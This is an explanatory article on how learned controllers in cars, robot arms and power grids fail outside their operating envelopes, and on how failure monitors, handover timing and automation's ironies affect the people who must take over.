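# When learned controllers reach their limits: predicting failure and handing control back to people

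## What an operating envelope is and how control passes to a person

An automatic controller steers a machine or process without continuous human input. Examples include aircraft autopilots, lane-keeping systems in cars and the software that balances power grids. Every controller performs acceptably only in some conditions, which make up its operating envelope. When conditions move outside the envelope, something else has to take over, often a person. Passing control to that person is called a handover.

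Engineers traditionally built controllers from explicit rules and documented their limits along with the rules. Many newer systems are learned controllers, usually neural networks trained on data or simulated experience to map observations to actions. Their limits result from that training and nobody has listed them, so the people who must take over cannot easily tell when they will need to.

### Written rules and trained networks

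A controller works in a loop. Sensors produce an observation, the controller turns it into an action, motors or switches carry out the action, and the sensors then observe the machine's new state. In symbols, a = π(o), where o is the observation, a is the action and π is the mapping from observation to action, which robotics researchers call a policy. In a simple cruise control, o is the car's speed, a is the throttle opening, and π is a formula that opens the throttle further the more the speed is below the target.

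An engineer who writes π for a rule-based controller can also write down the conditions in which π should stop applying. Airliner autopilots have such conditions. An autopilot relies on airspeed readings, which come from small forward-facing probes called pitot tubes. On June 1, 2009, ice crystals obstructed the probes of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, and the speed readings stopped agreeing with one another. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system rejected the air data, disengaged the autopilot and autothrottle, and switched to a control mode with fewer protections against leaving the safe range of flight. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the French investigators, who also cited "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". The autopilot itself disconnected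 as intended, because its designers had foreseen that speed readings might disagree and had specified that limit in advance.

A neural network has no such clause unless somebody adds one. Training adjusts a large set of numbers in the network until its outputs match good actions on the training examples. In use, the network applies the same multiplications and additions to any input of the right size and outputs an action. It does this even when the input is out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data.

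Tests of vision-language-action models show this. These networks take camera images and a written instruction and return movements for a robot arm. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers removed the salad dressing that one model had learned to pick up, and the arm still performed the grasp where the dressing usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with strings such as "xxx", the arm made nearly the same movement as before. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) named a different object in the instruction, and in nearly all runs the arm went for the old one. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) reports the same result for a model that puts fruit on a plate. When the instruction named a different fruit, the arm reached for the original one in 10 of 10 episodes. When the researchers moved the target fruit, the arm grasped it in its new position in only 3 of 18 episodes, though a correct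 reach with a fumbled grasp counted as a failure.

The movements in these tests were smooth and purposeful, so a bystander who did not know the instruction would have seen nothing wrong. This is a silent failure, in which the controller keeps acting wrongly and gives no warning.

The defect varies from model to model. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) covers four newer policies and finds that changing the instruction does alter both their success rates and the action predictions inside the networks, but replacing a single noun had only a limited effect on two of the models in three of four groups of tasks. According to *ForkCast* (2026), such policies can still perform worse when something hides the target or displaces an object. Better training may well remove particular errors like these, but the policies will still return an action every time.

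### Declared and implicit envelopes

A learned controller's declared envelope is the set of conditions in which its designers say people may use it. Its implicit envelope is the set of conditions in which it actually performs acceptably. Training determines the implicit envelope, and no document lists it. Designers of rule-based controllers also misjudge where their rules work, but another engineer can look for the gap by reading the rules, whereas a trained network has nothing comparable to read.

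The maker of a lane-keeping network might declare it fit for motorways in dry daylight. Any stretch of road would then fall into one of four cases.

| | The network is competent | The network is not competent |
|---|---|---|
| **Declared** | Dry motorway with clear markings: normal operation | Dry motorway where roadworks have left two sets of markings: the network stays on and steers wrongly |
| **Not declared** | Motorway in light rain: the network would cope, but a person has to drive | Country road under snow: a person drives, and needs to |

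The roadworks are the dangerous case. They meet every condition in the declaration, so a check against it raises no alarm, and the maker has told the driver that the system works under those conditions. Ruling out light rain makes the system less convenient, and it can also weaken the declaration's influence on drivers. A driver who tries the system in the rain and finds that it works has some reason to take the declaration less seriously next time, perhaps in snow.

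The maker can shrink the declared envelope so that fewer roadworks fall inside it, but the car will then hand over control more often in conditions that the network would have managed. This only works for conditions that somebody can name in advance, and a problem such as doubled lane markings may be noticed only after a car has followed the wrong set.

People cannot easily learn where a controller's operating envelope ends by watching it work. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) point out that people infer what other people can do from what they see them do, and that this inference does not carry over to machines that succeed and fail in non-human ways. A colleague who parks a truck neatly can presumably also tell a truck from a bridge, but we can't assume the same of a learned controller. They add that these machines generally have no built-in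 way to assess or report their own competence, so the machines cannot correct people's mistaken inferences.

### The operational design domain and the fallback

Road vehicles have the most developed form of declared envelope, the operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) uses the engineering society SAE's definition of an ODD as the operating conditions for which designers specifically built a driving automation system or one of its features. These conditions can include weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road or traffic. The ISO vocabulary entry *operational design domain* gives the example of a feature that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in low-speed traffic, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction.

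The definition covers the conditions a vehicle was designed to operate in, but the vehicle may still be unable to handle some situations inside its ODD. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, collects crash reports under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). The order lets companies claim confidentiality over whether a vehicle was inside its ODD, so outsiders may not find out.

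The fallback is the person, simpler controller or safe stop that takes over when a controller stops. SAE's standard J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), and much of the difference between them is who must act as the fallback. In NHTSA's summary, a Level 1 system assists with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system can control both. At both levels the driver must stay fully engaged and is therefore always the fallback. A Level 3 system performs the whole driving task in some circumstances, but a person must be ready to take back control on request. A Level 4 system can drive without a person on standby within a limited domain, and a Level 5 system can do so without that limit.

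SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) explains that a level describes the role each party is meant to have, which may differ from what the party does. A driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Similarly, calling a system "Level 3" assigns the fallback to a person without showing that the person can perform it.

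The step from Level 2 to Level 3 also assumes that the system can manage all situations reasonably expected within its ODD. According to a UN rule on driver assistance, available through EUR-Lex, only systems at Level 3 and above may let the driver disengage from driving because, by definition, only they have this ability. In the terms used above, the declared envelope must lie inside the implicit one. Whether this holds for a learned controller is a factual question that the definition does not settle.

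Regulators have begun to require a fallback for when the person does not take control. A figure in ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) already shows a Level 3 vehicle that stops in its lane when the user fails to respond. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, reports that a mandatory Chinese standard published in July 2026 requires a minimum-risk maneuver in that situation for new vehicle types from July 2027. A UN forum approved global rules for automated driving in June 2026. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's summary, these rules include a similar requirement and also require verification that the user is ready before control passes. The version for countries that use UN type approval is still a draft. According to the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting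 parties object within six months of July 30, 2026.

### How handovers begin

The easiest handover is a planned one, made while the controller is working normally. The system can locate the edge of the declared envelope in advance, such as a motorway exit on the map, and warn the person minutes ahead. Planning this handover requires only the declared envelope.

Other handovers start with a failure monitor, a component that checks the controller while it runs and raises an alarm when failure seems likely. The speed comparison on Flight 447 was a very simple monitor. Monitoring a learned controller is harder because the monitor has to estimate how close the controller is to limits that nobody has specified.

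The person can also start the handover, because of something on the road or because the controller's behavior looks odd. Designers make this easy at the lower levels of automation. For example, a Level 2 system disengages immediately when the driver requests it, according to the table of roles reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. This kind of handover depends on the person watching and being able to recognize the problem.

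Finally, a silent failure can force a handover. No alarm sounds, so the person discovers the failure from its effects, for example after the car has crossed a lane line.

A controller can disengage, or stop controlling, before the person is effectively in charge. NHTSA's order allows for this gap by counting a system as engaged in a crash if it was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. A project note from the University of Michigan's *It's the Transitions…!* (2019) says that in aviation and other complex domains, performance tends to break down at transitions and in abnormal conditions, including when a system transfers control without adequate warning. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves people with the tasks that are hardest for them.

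### The handover time budget

For a handover to prevent harm, the following has to hold:

time to harm > detection time + alert time + time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act

Time to harm runs from when the trouble begins to the last moment when the right action would still prevent the harm. Detection time is how long the monitor takes to detect the trouble, and alert time is how long the system then takes to get a signal to the person. The last three terms are the times the person needs to register the signal, work out what is wrong and start the right action. Lead time is the interval between the alarm and the last moment when the right action would still prevent the harm. It equals time to harm minus detection time and alert time, and it has to cover all three of the person's steps.

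Suppose a car is traveling at 30 meters per second (108 km/h) when roadworks that its network cannot handle come into view 240 meters ahead. If the car brakes at 6 meters per second squared, it needs 75 meters to stop. To stop before the roadworks, the driver must start braking within the first 165 meters, which the car covers in 5.5 seconds.

Suppose evening demand will push a power line past its limit in 60 minutes, and the learned controller managing the grid has no remedy. A power station could relieve the line but needs 20 minutes to change its output, so the order must go out within 40 minutes. All the figures here and in the table are illustrative.

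| | Car | Grid control room |
|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | 5.5 s | 40 min |
| Detection | 1.0 s | 10 min |
| Alert | 0.5 s | 1 min |
| Lead time left for the person | 4.0 s | 29 min |
| Notice | 1.0 s | 2 min |
| Diagnose | 1.5 s | 15 min |
| Act | 1.0 s | 5 min |
| Margin | 0.5 s | 7 min |

Both handovers narrowly succeed. In the car, a driver who is looking at a phone and needs one extra second to notice the alarm would run out of time. Experiments show that how long drivers take depends heavily on what they were doing beforehand. The car can also give the driver more time by slowing down early. Approaching the same roadworks at 20 meters per second gives the driver a little over 10 seconds instead of 5.5.

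In the control room, the person spends most of their time on diagnosis. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes grid engineers who work through possible remedies by hand, using forecasts, simulation tools and their own experience. It also cites a proposal for a grid assistant that sends alarms in advance when confidence in its own actions is low. Tests on simulated grids set a window in which such an alarm has to arrive. If the monitor in the example had needed 20 minutes instead of 10, the operators would have found the right remedy 3 minutes too late.

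### False alarms and misses

A monitor can raise a false alarm, which is an alarm with no failure after it, or it can miss a failure, which means giving no usable alarm beforehand. An alarm that leaves the driver one second to respond also counts as a miss in practice, because it comes too late to use.

Most monitors compute a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Engineers can lower the threshold to get earlier alarms and fewer misses, but they will also get more false alarms. Because failures are rare, false alarms soon outnumber true ones. Suppose a controller fails on one trip in 1,000, and its monitor gives usable warning of 95% of failures but also raises an alarm on 2% of the trips that would have gone well. Over 1,000 trips, the monitor will raise an average of about 20 false alarms and slightly less than one true alarm. An operator who has answered 20 false alarms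 has little reason to hurry for the next one, and will take longer to notice and diagnose a problem.

False alarms are also hard to count once a system is in use. If the person takes over after an alarm and nothing bad happens, the controller may have been about to fail, or it may have been fine. Researchers can find out in a simulator by ignoring the alarm and letting the controller continue, but they mostly cannot do this on a public road.

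## Why a trained controller's limits are written down nowhere

Nobody can list in advance the conditions in which a learned controller will fail, and the reasons lie in how training works.

### What training guarantees

Learning theory guarantees that a trained network's average error on new inputs will be about as low as it was in training, provided there were enough training examples and the new inputs come from the same probability distribution. This means that the same kinds of situation must turn up as often as they did in training. When the situations or their frequencies change, which researchers call distribution shift, the guarantee no longer applies. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that the assumption of an unchanged distribution rarely holds in practice, giving the example of a self-driving car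 that meets new driving conditions.

The guarantee also covers only the average error rate. A network that steers wrongly for one hour in 10,000 has the same average whether those hours are scattered at random or all spent in wet tunnels. An operator could prepare for errors in wet tunnels, but the average doesn't show that the errors happen there.

A controller may still work after losing the guarantee. Networks often work on inputs unlike their training data, and sometimes fail on inputs that look ordinary to a person. The edge of the implicit envelope is therefore different from the edge of the training data. For a controller that steers from a camera with a million pixels, the envelope's edge is a surface in a space with a million dimensions, and its position depends on all of the network's weights together. There is no reason to expect that surface to match the everyday words, such as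 "rain" or "roadworks", that people use to define an operational design domain.

### Rare combinations of conditions

Suppose a wet road, roadworks and a dirty camera lens each occur in 5% of driving hours, independently of one another. All three coincide in 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125% of hours, or 12.5 of every 100,000 hours a fleet records. Adding a fourth condition of the same kind cuts that to less than 38 minutes. The number of combinations also grows quickly, since 20 such conditions form 1,140 sets of three and 4,845 sets of four.

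Research datasets are much smaller than this imaginary fleet's. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained driving policies on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which has over 400,000 scenes of nine seconds each. That is at most about 1,000 hours of driving, which would contain the three-way combination for seven or eight minutes. Their simulator could not handle traffic lights or overpasses, so they removed scenes with either and kept about 90,000. Readers of the paper can therefore learn that two of the policies never trained on a traffic light, but there is no such record of gaps that arise by chance because some combination never came up.

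Real conditions are also seldom independent. Ice and darkness, for example, occur together more often than multiplying their separate frequencies would suggest, so designers can't calculate which combinations their data cover from how often each condition occurs.

### How errors compound

Many controllers learn by imitation. A network learns to copy the actions of an expert, such as a human driver, from recordings. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car drifting toward the edge. If the network steers slightly wrong, the car reaches a position with fewer training examples. The network is then more likely to make another error, which may take the car further out, a problem known as compounding error.

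Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how bad it can get:

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

Here T is the number of steps, J(π) is the network's expected total cost over those steps, J(π\*) is the expert's, and ε is the probability that the network chooses a different action from the expert. The square comes from the worst case, in which the network never recovers from its first mistake. On each of the T steps, the chance of making that first mistake is on average at most ε, and the mistake can make up to T steps go badly.

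The bound assumes that each step costs between 0 and 1 and that the network trains only on the expert's recordings. Its ε is measured in the states that the expert visits, as it would be in an ordinary test on held-out recordings. On many tasks the extra cost stays well below T²ε, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that on some problems it does grow with the square of T.

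A controller that acts 10 times a second and differs from the expert once in 10,000 steps takes 600 steps in one minute, so T is 600. If its errors had no effect on later inputs, it would make 0.06 errors in that minute on average. The bound allows for 36 errors. Over two minutes, the figures are 0.12 and 144.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learned controller drives, the expert labels each state the controller reaches with the right action, and the network retrains on the enlarged dataset. The extra loss then grows only in proportion to the run length T, provided that the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the run, DAgger may not improve the guarantee.

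Continuous actions, such as steering angles, can make matters worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control problems in which disturbances die away by themselves, and proves that a smooth, deterministic policy trained only on expert recordings can still have an error that grows exponentially with T. In the construction, the recordings fit two different machines, and no such policy can copy the expert closely while keeping both machines stable. In a simulation of one such problem, sending no commands eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies. Plain imitation does work if the recordings cover the possible states widely enough, and policies that predict several actions at a time can also avoid the problem.

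Through compounding error, a car's own steering can take it outside the controller's implicit envelope even while the road and weather stay within the declared one. An operator who checks only external conditions will not detect this.

### Networks that pass the same tests

Suppose two networks both drive well in every recorded test. One brakes for anything solid in its path, while the other keeps a fixed distance from the vehicle in front. They behave alike on busy roads and differ only when a fallen tree blocks an empty road. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training task is underspecified when many different networks would satisfy it equally well, so a good test score doesn't show which one the designer has.

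Jeon and colleagues found signs of this in their driving policies. They randomly removed other vehicles from 10,000 test scenes, which should have made driving easier. With no other vehicles left, the policies went off the road more often and made less progress toward their goals. They had apparently come to depend on traffic in a way that ordinary scores did not show. The effect shrank with more training data.

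They also used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a chosen fact from a network's internal activations, to find where the network expected a nearby vehicle to be one to four seconds later. In the imitation-trained policy, the signal for the relevant vehicle was weak and diffuse until the last 10 steps, or one second, before a collision. A policy trained by trial and error in simulation showed a similar pattern, though it crashed too rarely for firm conclusions. The driver in the earlier roadworks example needed 3.5 seconds to notice, diagnose and act, so an alarm based on this signal would come too late, although other signals might appear sooner.

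To test whether bad predictions cause bad plans, the researchers altered the internal prediction for one vehicle and checked whether the car's planned path changed. It changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error policy and 40 of 64 for a third model that predicts the paths of several vehicles. This is good evidence that the predictions influence the plans. The evidence that correcting a wrong prediction repairs a plan is weaker, because only 34 of the 181 cases tested it. In the others, the researchers altered the prediction to create a conflict and checked whether the plan avoided it. They also used a probe to read the plans, so the experiment doesn't show that a car would have avoided a crash.

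### Blind spots from simulation

Simulators can easily supply rare combinations, but only those that their makers thought to include. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. Its internal representation does not distinguish an ambulance from a large white car, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. More training in the same simulator would not help. Uncertainty estimates are also misleading here, because the network has handled many large white cars successfully and is therefore highly confident.

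Their method uses a person to find such blind spots. The person either demonstrates the task or corrects the controller, which produces labels for whether the controller's action was acceptable in each situation. The labels conflict because a car and an ambulance can look the same to the controller. A majority vote would mark a situation as safe if the controller acted correctly nine times out of 10, as MIT News' *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"* explains. The researchers instead estimate how noisy the labels are, then train a model to predict the probability that an observation is a blind spot. When the probability is high, the controller asks for help.

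This method predicted blind spots better than the baselines in two game environments. It relies on blind spots correlating with something the controller can observe, such as a vehicle's size or color. In the ambulance example, the controller would have to ask for help with large white vehicles in general, and most of those requests would be false alarms.

A network may also have learned to ignore information that its sensors provide. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) studied this case in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* and dropped the assumption that the human helper is always right. Their example is a driver who recognizes ambulances but has little experience with large trucks. The method learns separate blind-spot models for the controller and the person, and gives control to whichever is less likely to make a serious error. They also explain that flagging everything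 that differs from the simulator would work poorly, because some differences, such as the color of trees, don't affect how to drive.

### Retraining moves the edge

When a controller fails, its developers usually retrain it. In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2,843 disengagements of automated cars in Chinese cities and developed a way to retrain a driving policy on such cases. Working back from the driver's takeover, their method looks for the first point at which another road user behaved unlike those in the policy's training history. If it finds none, it classes the takeover as casual and discards it. Otherwise, it treats that point as the start of the failure and retrains the policy on simulated variations of the event, such as a cyclist rushing across the road. The retrained policy handled the original cases and similar ones better.

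Retraining is useful, but it changes the implicit envelope without describing the change. A safety driver who has learned to take over near fast cyclists now has an outdated idea of the car's limits. The new weights may also change the car's behavior in situations where nobody meant to change it. Zhou and colleagues had to guard against the policy becoming too cautious after retraining. Image classifiers provide a clearer example. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to be uncertain about unfamiliar kinds of object, and its accuracy on altered images of familiar objects fell by more than 10%.

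Developers can rerun old tests after each update to look for lost abilities, but those tests cover only conditions somebody has already thought of.

### Whether unfamiliar inputs can be detected

Even if nobody can describe the envelope, a monitor might detect inputs that are out of distribution, but it has only familiar inputs to learn from. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when these are enough. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's error gets as close as one likes to the best achievable as familiar examples accumulate, whichever unfamiliar inputs it faces from a specified range. They proved that detection is not learnable in general when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, and that it can remain impossible when they do not. Garov and Chaudhuri strengthened the second result and found extra assumptions that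 make detection possible.

| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| They may overlap | Not in general |
| They never overlap | Not in general |
| A known minimum distance separates them | Yes, but no fixed number of examples is always enough |
| As above, and familiar inputs lie within a region of limited size | Yes, with a fixed number of examples |

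A minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs lets the monitor classify inputs that fall between its examples. Suppose the training data include speeds of 24 and 25 meters per second. Without further assumptions, 24.5 could be familiar or unfamiliar. If unfamiliar speeds always differ from familiar ones by more than 1 meter per second, 24.5 must be familiar.

Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, though their theory supports detection when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in content and style. Some of a controller's inputs are likely to differ this clearly, such as a camera image blocked by mud. But many other changes are gradual, as when a road goes from dry to damp to icy with no gap in between, and the theorems are of little use for detecting them.

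Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Common detectors measure either how uncertain a network is about its answer or how far its internal features lie from those of the training data, and neither quantity shows whether the input is of a kind the network was not trained on. The researchers trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard feature-distance detector scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the classifier could do its task without learning the features that separate dogs from cats. Across 14 larger models, detectors based on uncertainty missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images when set to accept 95% of familiar ones. These experiments used image and text classifiers, so the figures do not apply to controllers, and novelty detectors can do better on a particular machine. But controllers have the same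 underlying problem, since they also learn only the distinctions that their task rewards.

For a handover, unfamiliarity is in any case only a stand-in for what matters, which is whether the controller is about to act badly.

### What formal verification can map

Formal verification tries to prove where a controller is safe. The most common approach for neural controllers is reachability analysis. The engineer supplies the network, equations for the machine's motion, a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states. The software calculates, step by step, a region certain to contain every state the machine could reach. If this region contains no unsafe states, the controller is safe for every starting state in the set. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive, because the region also includes states the machine can't reach.

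A successful proof puts part of the implicit envelope in writing, but current tools can prove only small parts. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) tested a new tool on 12 standard problems with between two and 12 state variables, such as position and speed. The safety requirement holds in eight of these, and the tool proved it in six, taking half a second for a cruise control problem and over 14 minutes for a navigation problem. It also calculated the reachable states for the four problems in which the requirement fails. None of the six tools compared could certify a quadrotor drone or a two-dimensional spacecraft docking. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), this kind of analysis has been limited to controllers with hundreds of neurons, and directly verifying motion planners with millions is intractable.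 That paper instead uses a small, verified controller to follow the large network's plans.

Faster tools will extend these limits, but a proof also depends on the equations that the engineer supplies. The controllers in Akinwande and colleagues' problems receive the state variables directly, whereas a car's network receives camera images, and nobody has equations for everything that might appear in front of a camera. Verification can establish that a controller brakes in time if its distance reading is right to within a meter, but not in which weather the reading will be that accurate. Engineers in industry widely use simulation to sample many more conditions, but *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) points out that sampling gives no formal guarantee.

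### Whether broader training solves the problem

Some of these difficulties might ease as policies train on more varied data. A network that has learned to handle wet roads, roadworks and dirty lenses separately may handle all three together without having seen the combination. Broad training could then extend the controller's unwritten limits much faster than the number of training hours suggests. It might also make performance decline gradually near those limits, giving people time to notice.

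Theory supports the first part, since widely spread recordings are one of the conditions under which Simchowitz and colleagues show that imitation avoids severe compounding error. Action chunking, which means predicting a short sequence of actions at once, also helps, and nearly all large current robot policies use it. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found that it reduces compounding error and improves robustness by making a single network behave somewhat like a group of networks whose errors partly cancel. However, the robot spends part of its time acting on observations that are several steps old.

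The evidence on whether scale helps is mixed. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, more data reduced collisions and departures from the road, but the imitation policy's gains leveled off after about 20,000 scenes. With more data, the networks got better at ignoring distant vehicles but still did not reliably pick out nearby ones that were closing in. These are small policies trained on one dataset, so larger and more varied training may well achieve more. The robot arms described earlier reached for the old object after the instruction had changed, which shows that a policy that has learned separate tasks cannot always combine what it learned. Newer policies did respond to changed instructions, which suggests that this can improve.

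Average success rates cannot show whether the edge becomes smoother, because a policy that gets slightly worse everywhere can have the same average as one that collapses in a few conditions. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change one condition in small steps and record how quickly performance falls.

A wider envelope would make people safer overall, but it would also make alarms harder to trust. In the earlier example, where the controller failed once per 1,000 trips, the monitor gave about 21 false alarms for each true one. If better training cut failures to one in 10,000 trips and the monitor stayed the same, it would give about 210 false alarms for each true one.

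## Why automation tends to fail in the situations hardest for people

A person who takes over from a controller often faces a harder situation than usual. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation, mainly for industrial plants and aircraft cockpits.

### What designers leave to the operator

Designers often see operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. But designers can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, and Bainbridge pointed out that this leaves the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The main ones are watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

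When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the process and it will need unusual actions, so the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average. This is difficult when the takeover is sudden. People who control a plant by hand know what it is doing and what it will probably do next, but that knowledge takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it. Someone who has to act within seconds must do without it. Lost manual skill and fading vigilance make taking over harder, but it would be hard without them. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 review that borrows Bainbridge's title, Strauch explains that even a fully proficient operator would struggle, because operators are called on only when the automation has failed or met something beyond its abilities.

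People have to handle the situations that a learned controller did not learn to handle. Situations that are rare in the training data are often rare in a driver's experience too, which is one reason to expect both the controller and the driver to have difficulty with them.

Handovers can be harder than ordinary operation for three reasons. The controller may fail mostly in hard situations, so most handovers happen in them. A single event, such as fog, can impair the controller and the person together. The controller may also compensate for a growing problem until it no longer can, then hand over a machine already near its limit.

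### Selection

Suppose 5% of situations are hard. The controller would fail in 0.1% of easy situations and 4% of hard ones, while a person would fail in 1% and 20%. In 100,000 situations, the controller would fail in 95 of the 95,000 easy ones and 200 of the 5,000 hard ones. If it hands control to the person in each of these cases, about 68% of the handovers happen in hard situations. The person then fails in about one of the 95 easy handovers and 40 of the 200 hard ones, or about 14% overall. The same person would fail in only about 2% of all situations if they were always in control.

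In general:

P(person fails after a handover) = [(1 − h) × cₑ × pₑ + h × cₕ × pₕ] / [(1 − h) × cₑ + h × cₕ]

Here h is the share of situations that are hard, cₑ and cₕ are the controller's failure rates in easy and hard situations, and pₑ and pₕ are the person's. The result is higher than the person's overall failure rate whenever both the controller and the person do worse in hard situations.

Improving the controller can raise this figure or lower it, depending on where the improvement comes.

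| Per 100,000 situations | Original controller | Tenfold fewer failures in easy situations | Tenfold fewer failures in hard situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handovers | 295 | 210 | 115 |
| Share of handovers that are hard | 68% | 95% | 17% |
| Handovers in which the person fails | 14% | 19% | 4% |
| Failures that nobody prevents | 41 | 40 | 5 |

Easy situations are common, so developers have the most data about them and may well fix the controller's failures there first. Handovers then become rarer and the person fails in a larger share of them, while the number of failures that neither the controller nor the person prevents hardly changes. Bainbridge made the related point that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the largest investment in training operators.

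The calculation assumes that every controller failure leads to a handover and that there are no false alarms. It also assumes that people perform as well just after taking over as they do when already in control, which is optimistic. Within each class of situation, it treats the controller's failures and the person's failures as unrelated.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, measured a selection effect using software in place of a person. They trained a neural network to drive in a simulator and saved it at five stages of training. A separate emergency-braking program detected obstacles with lidar, which measures distances using laser pulses. In the lightest traffic, without the braking program, the first version of the network crashed 0.95 times per kilometer and the last version 0.29 times. The program prevented 76% of the first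 version's crashes but only 57% of the last version's.

In one comparison, with twice as many vehicles on the road, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second without the braking program, but 18% more often with it. The fifth version must have had more crashes that the program could not prevent, because a drop in preventable crashes alone would not have raised the crash rate with the program. An engineer who measured the program's effectiveness on the second version and assumed that it stayed the same would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate with the program by 39%, averaged over all traffic conditions.

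These simulated cars crashed far more often than any real product would. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen, and do not estimate how common it is. The result is still a reason to test a controller and its fallback together after each round of training.

### Shared causes

Fog obscures both a car's camera images and its driver's view. A failed sensor can deprive the automation and the people of the same information, as on Air France Flight 447, where the autopilot and the pilots depended on the same blocked probes. In a power grid, one failed line can overload others until the grid is in a state new to both the controller and the operators.

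When the same conditions make both the controller and the person more likely to fail, handovers can go much worse even if the four failure rates in the calculation stay the same. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 hard situations involve dense fog. The controller fails in 16% of the foggy situations and 1% of the other hard ones, while the person fails in 60% of the foggy situations and 10% of the others. Across all hard situations, the controller still fails in 4% and the person in 20%. But the controller now hands over mainly in fog, so the person fails in 100 of the 200 hard handovers instead of 40. Across all handovers, the person's failure rate rises from 14% to 34%.

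Giving the person a separate source of information can help. Bainbridge cites a proposal to wire a plant's most important displays directly to the instruments, so that operators would still have them if the computer-generated displays failed.

A single cause can also affect many controllers at once, so that there are too few people to help them all. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis there to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but so many requests came at once that a backlog delayed some replies, which added to the congestion. The company temporarily paused its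 service in the area.

Each of those questions may have been easy to answer. Suppose a team can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receives 15. If an outage raises that to 60, the queue grows by 40 a minute. After 10 minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the next request will wait 20 minutes for an answer. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stalled taxis were also blocking others. Clearing them may have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a remote team that handles each car separately.

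Waymo responded by sending its cars information about regional power outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This reduces requests for human confirmation, but it also means that people check fewer of those decisions.

### Masking

Bainbridge described how automatic control can "camouflage" a growing fault by counteracting the changes it causes, so that operators see no trend until the fault is beyond control.

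Suppose a tire is slowly losing air and pulling a car to the left. Each second, the pull grows by 1% of the largest correction the lane-keeping system can make. For 100 seconds, the car stays in the middle of its lane and the driver notices nothing. Then the system reaches its limit and disengages, and the driver has to supply the whole correction at once. At 10 seconds, the driver could have handled the pull easily. Masking can therefore make an easy situation hard, whereas selection only determines which situations reach the person.

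Bainbridge's remedy was for the automation to monitor the process for unusual movements as well as control it. In the tire example, an alarm that sounded when the steering correction reached 60% of its limit would give the driver 40 seconds of warning, while one based on the car's position in the lane would give almost none.

This remedy is harder to apply when a learned controller is compensating for poor information. As snow covers the lane markings, a network may keep steering correctly using fewer and fewer of them. Its steering commands would look normal, so a monitor would need some other sign that the network had too little evidence left.

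Bainbridge concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously" and argued against designing computers to imitate the gradual decline of human performance. A gradual decline gives an operator more time only if the operator can see it.

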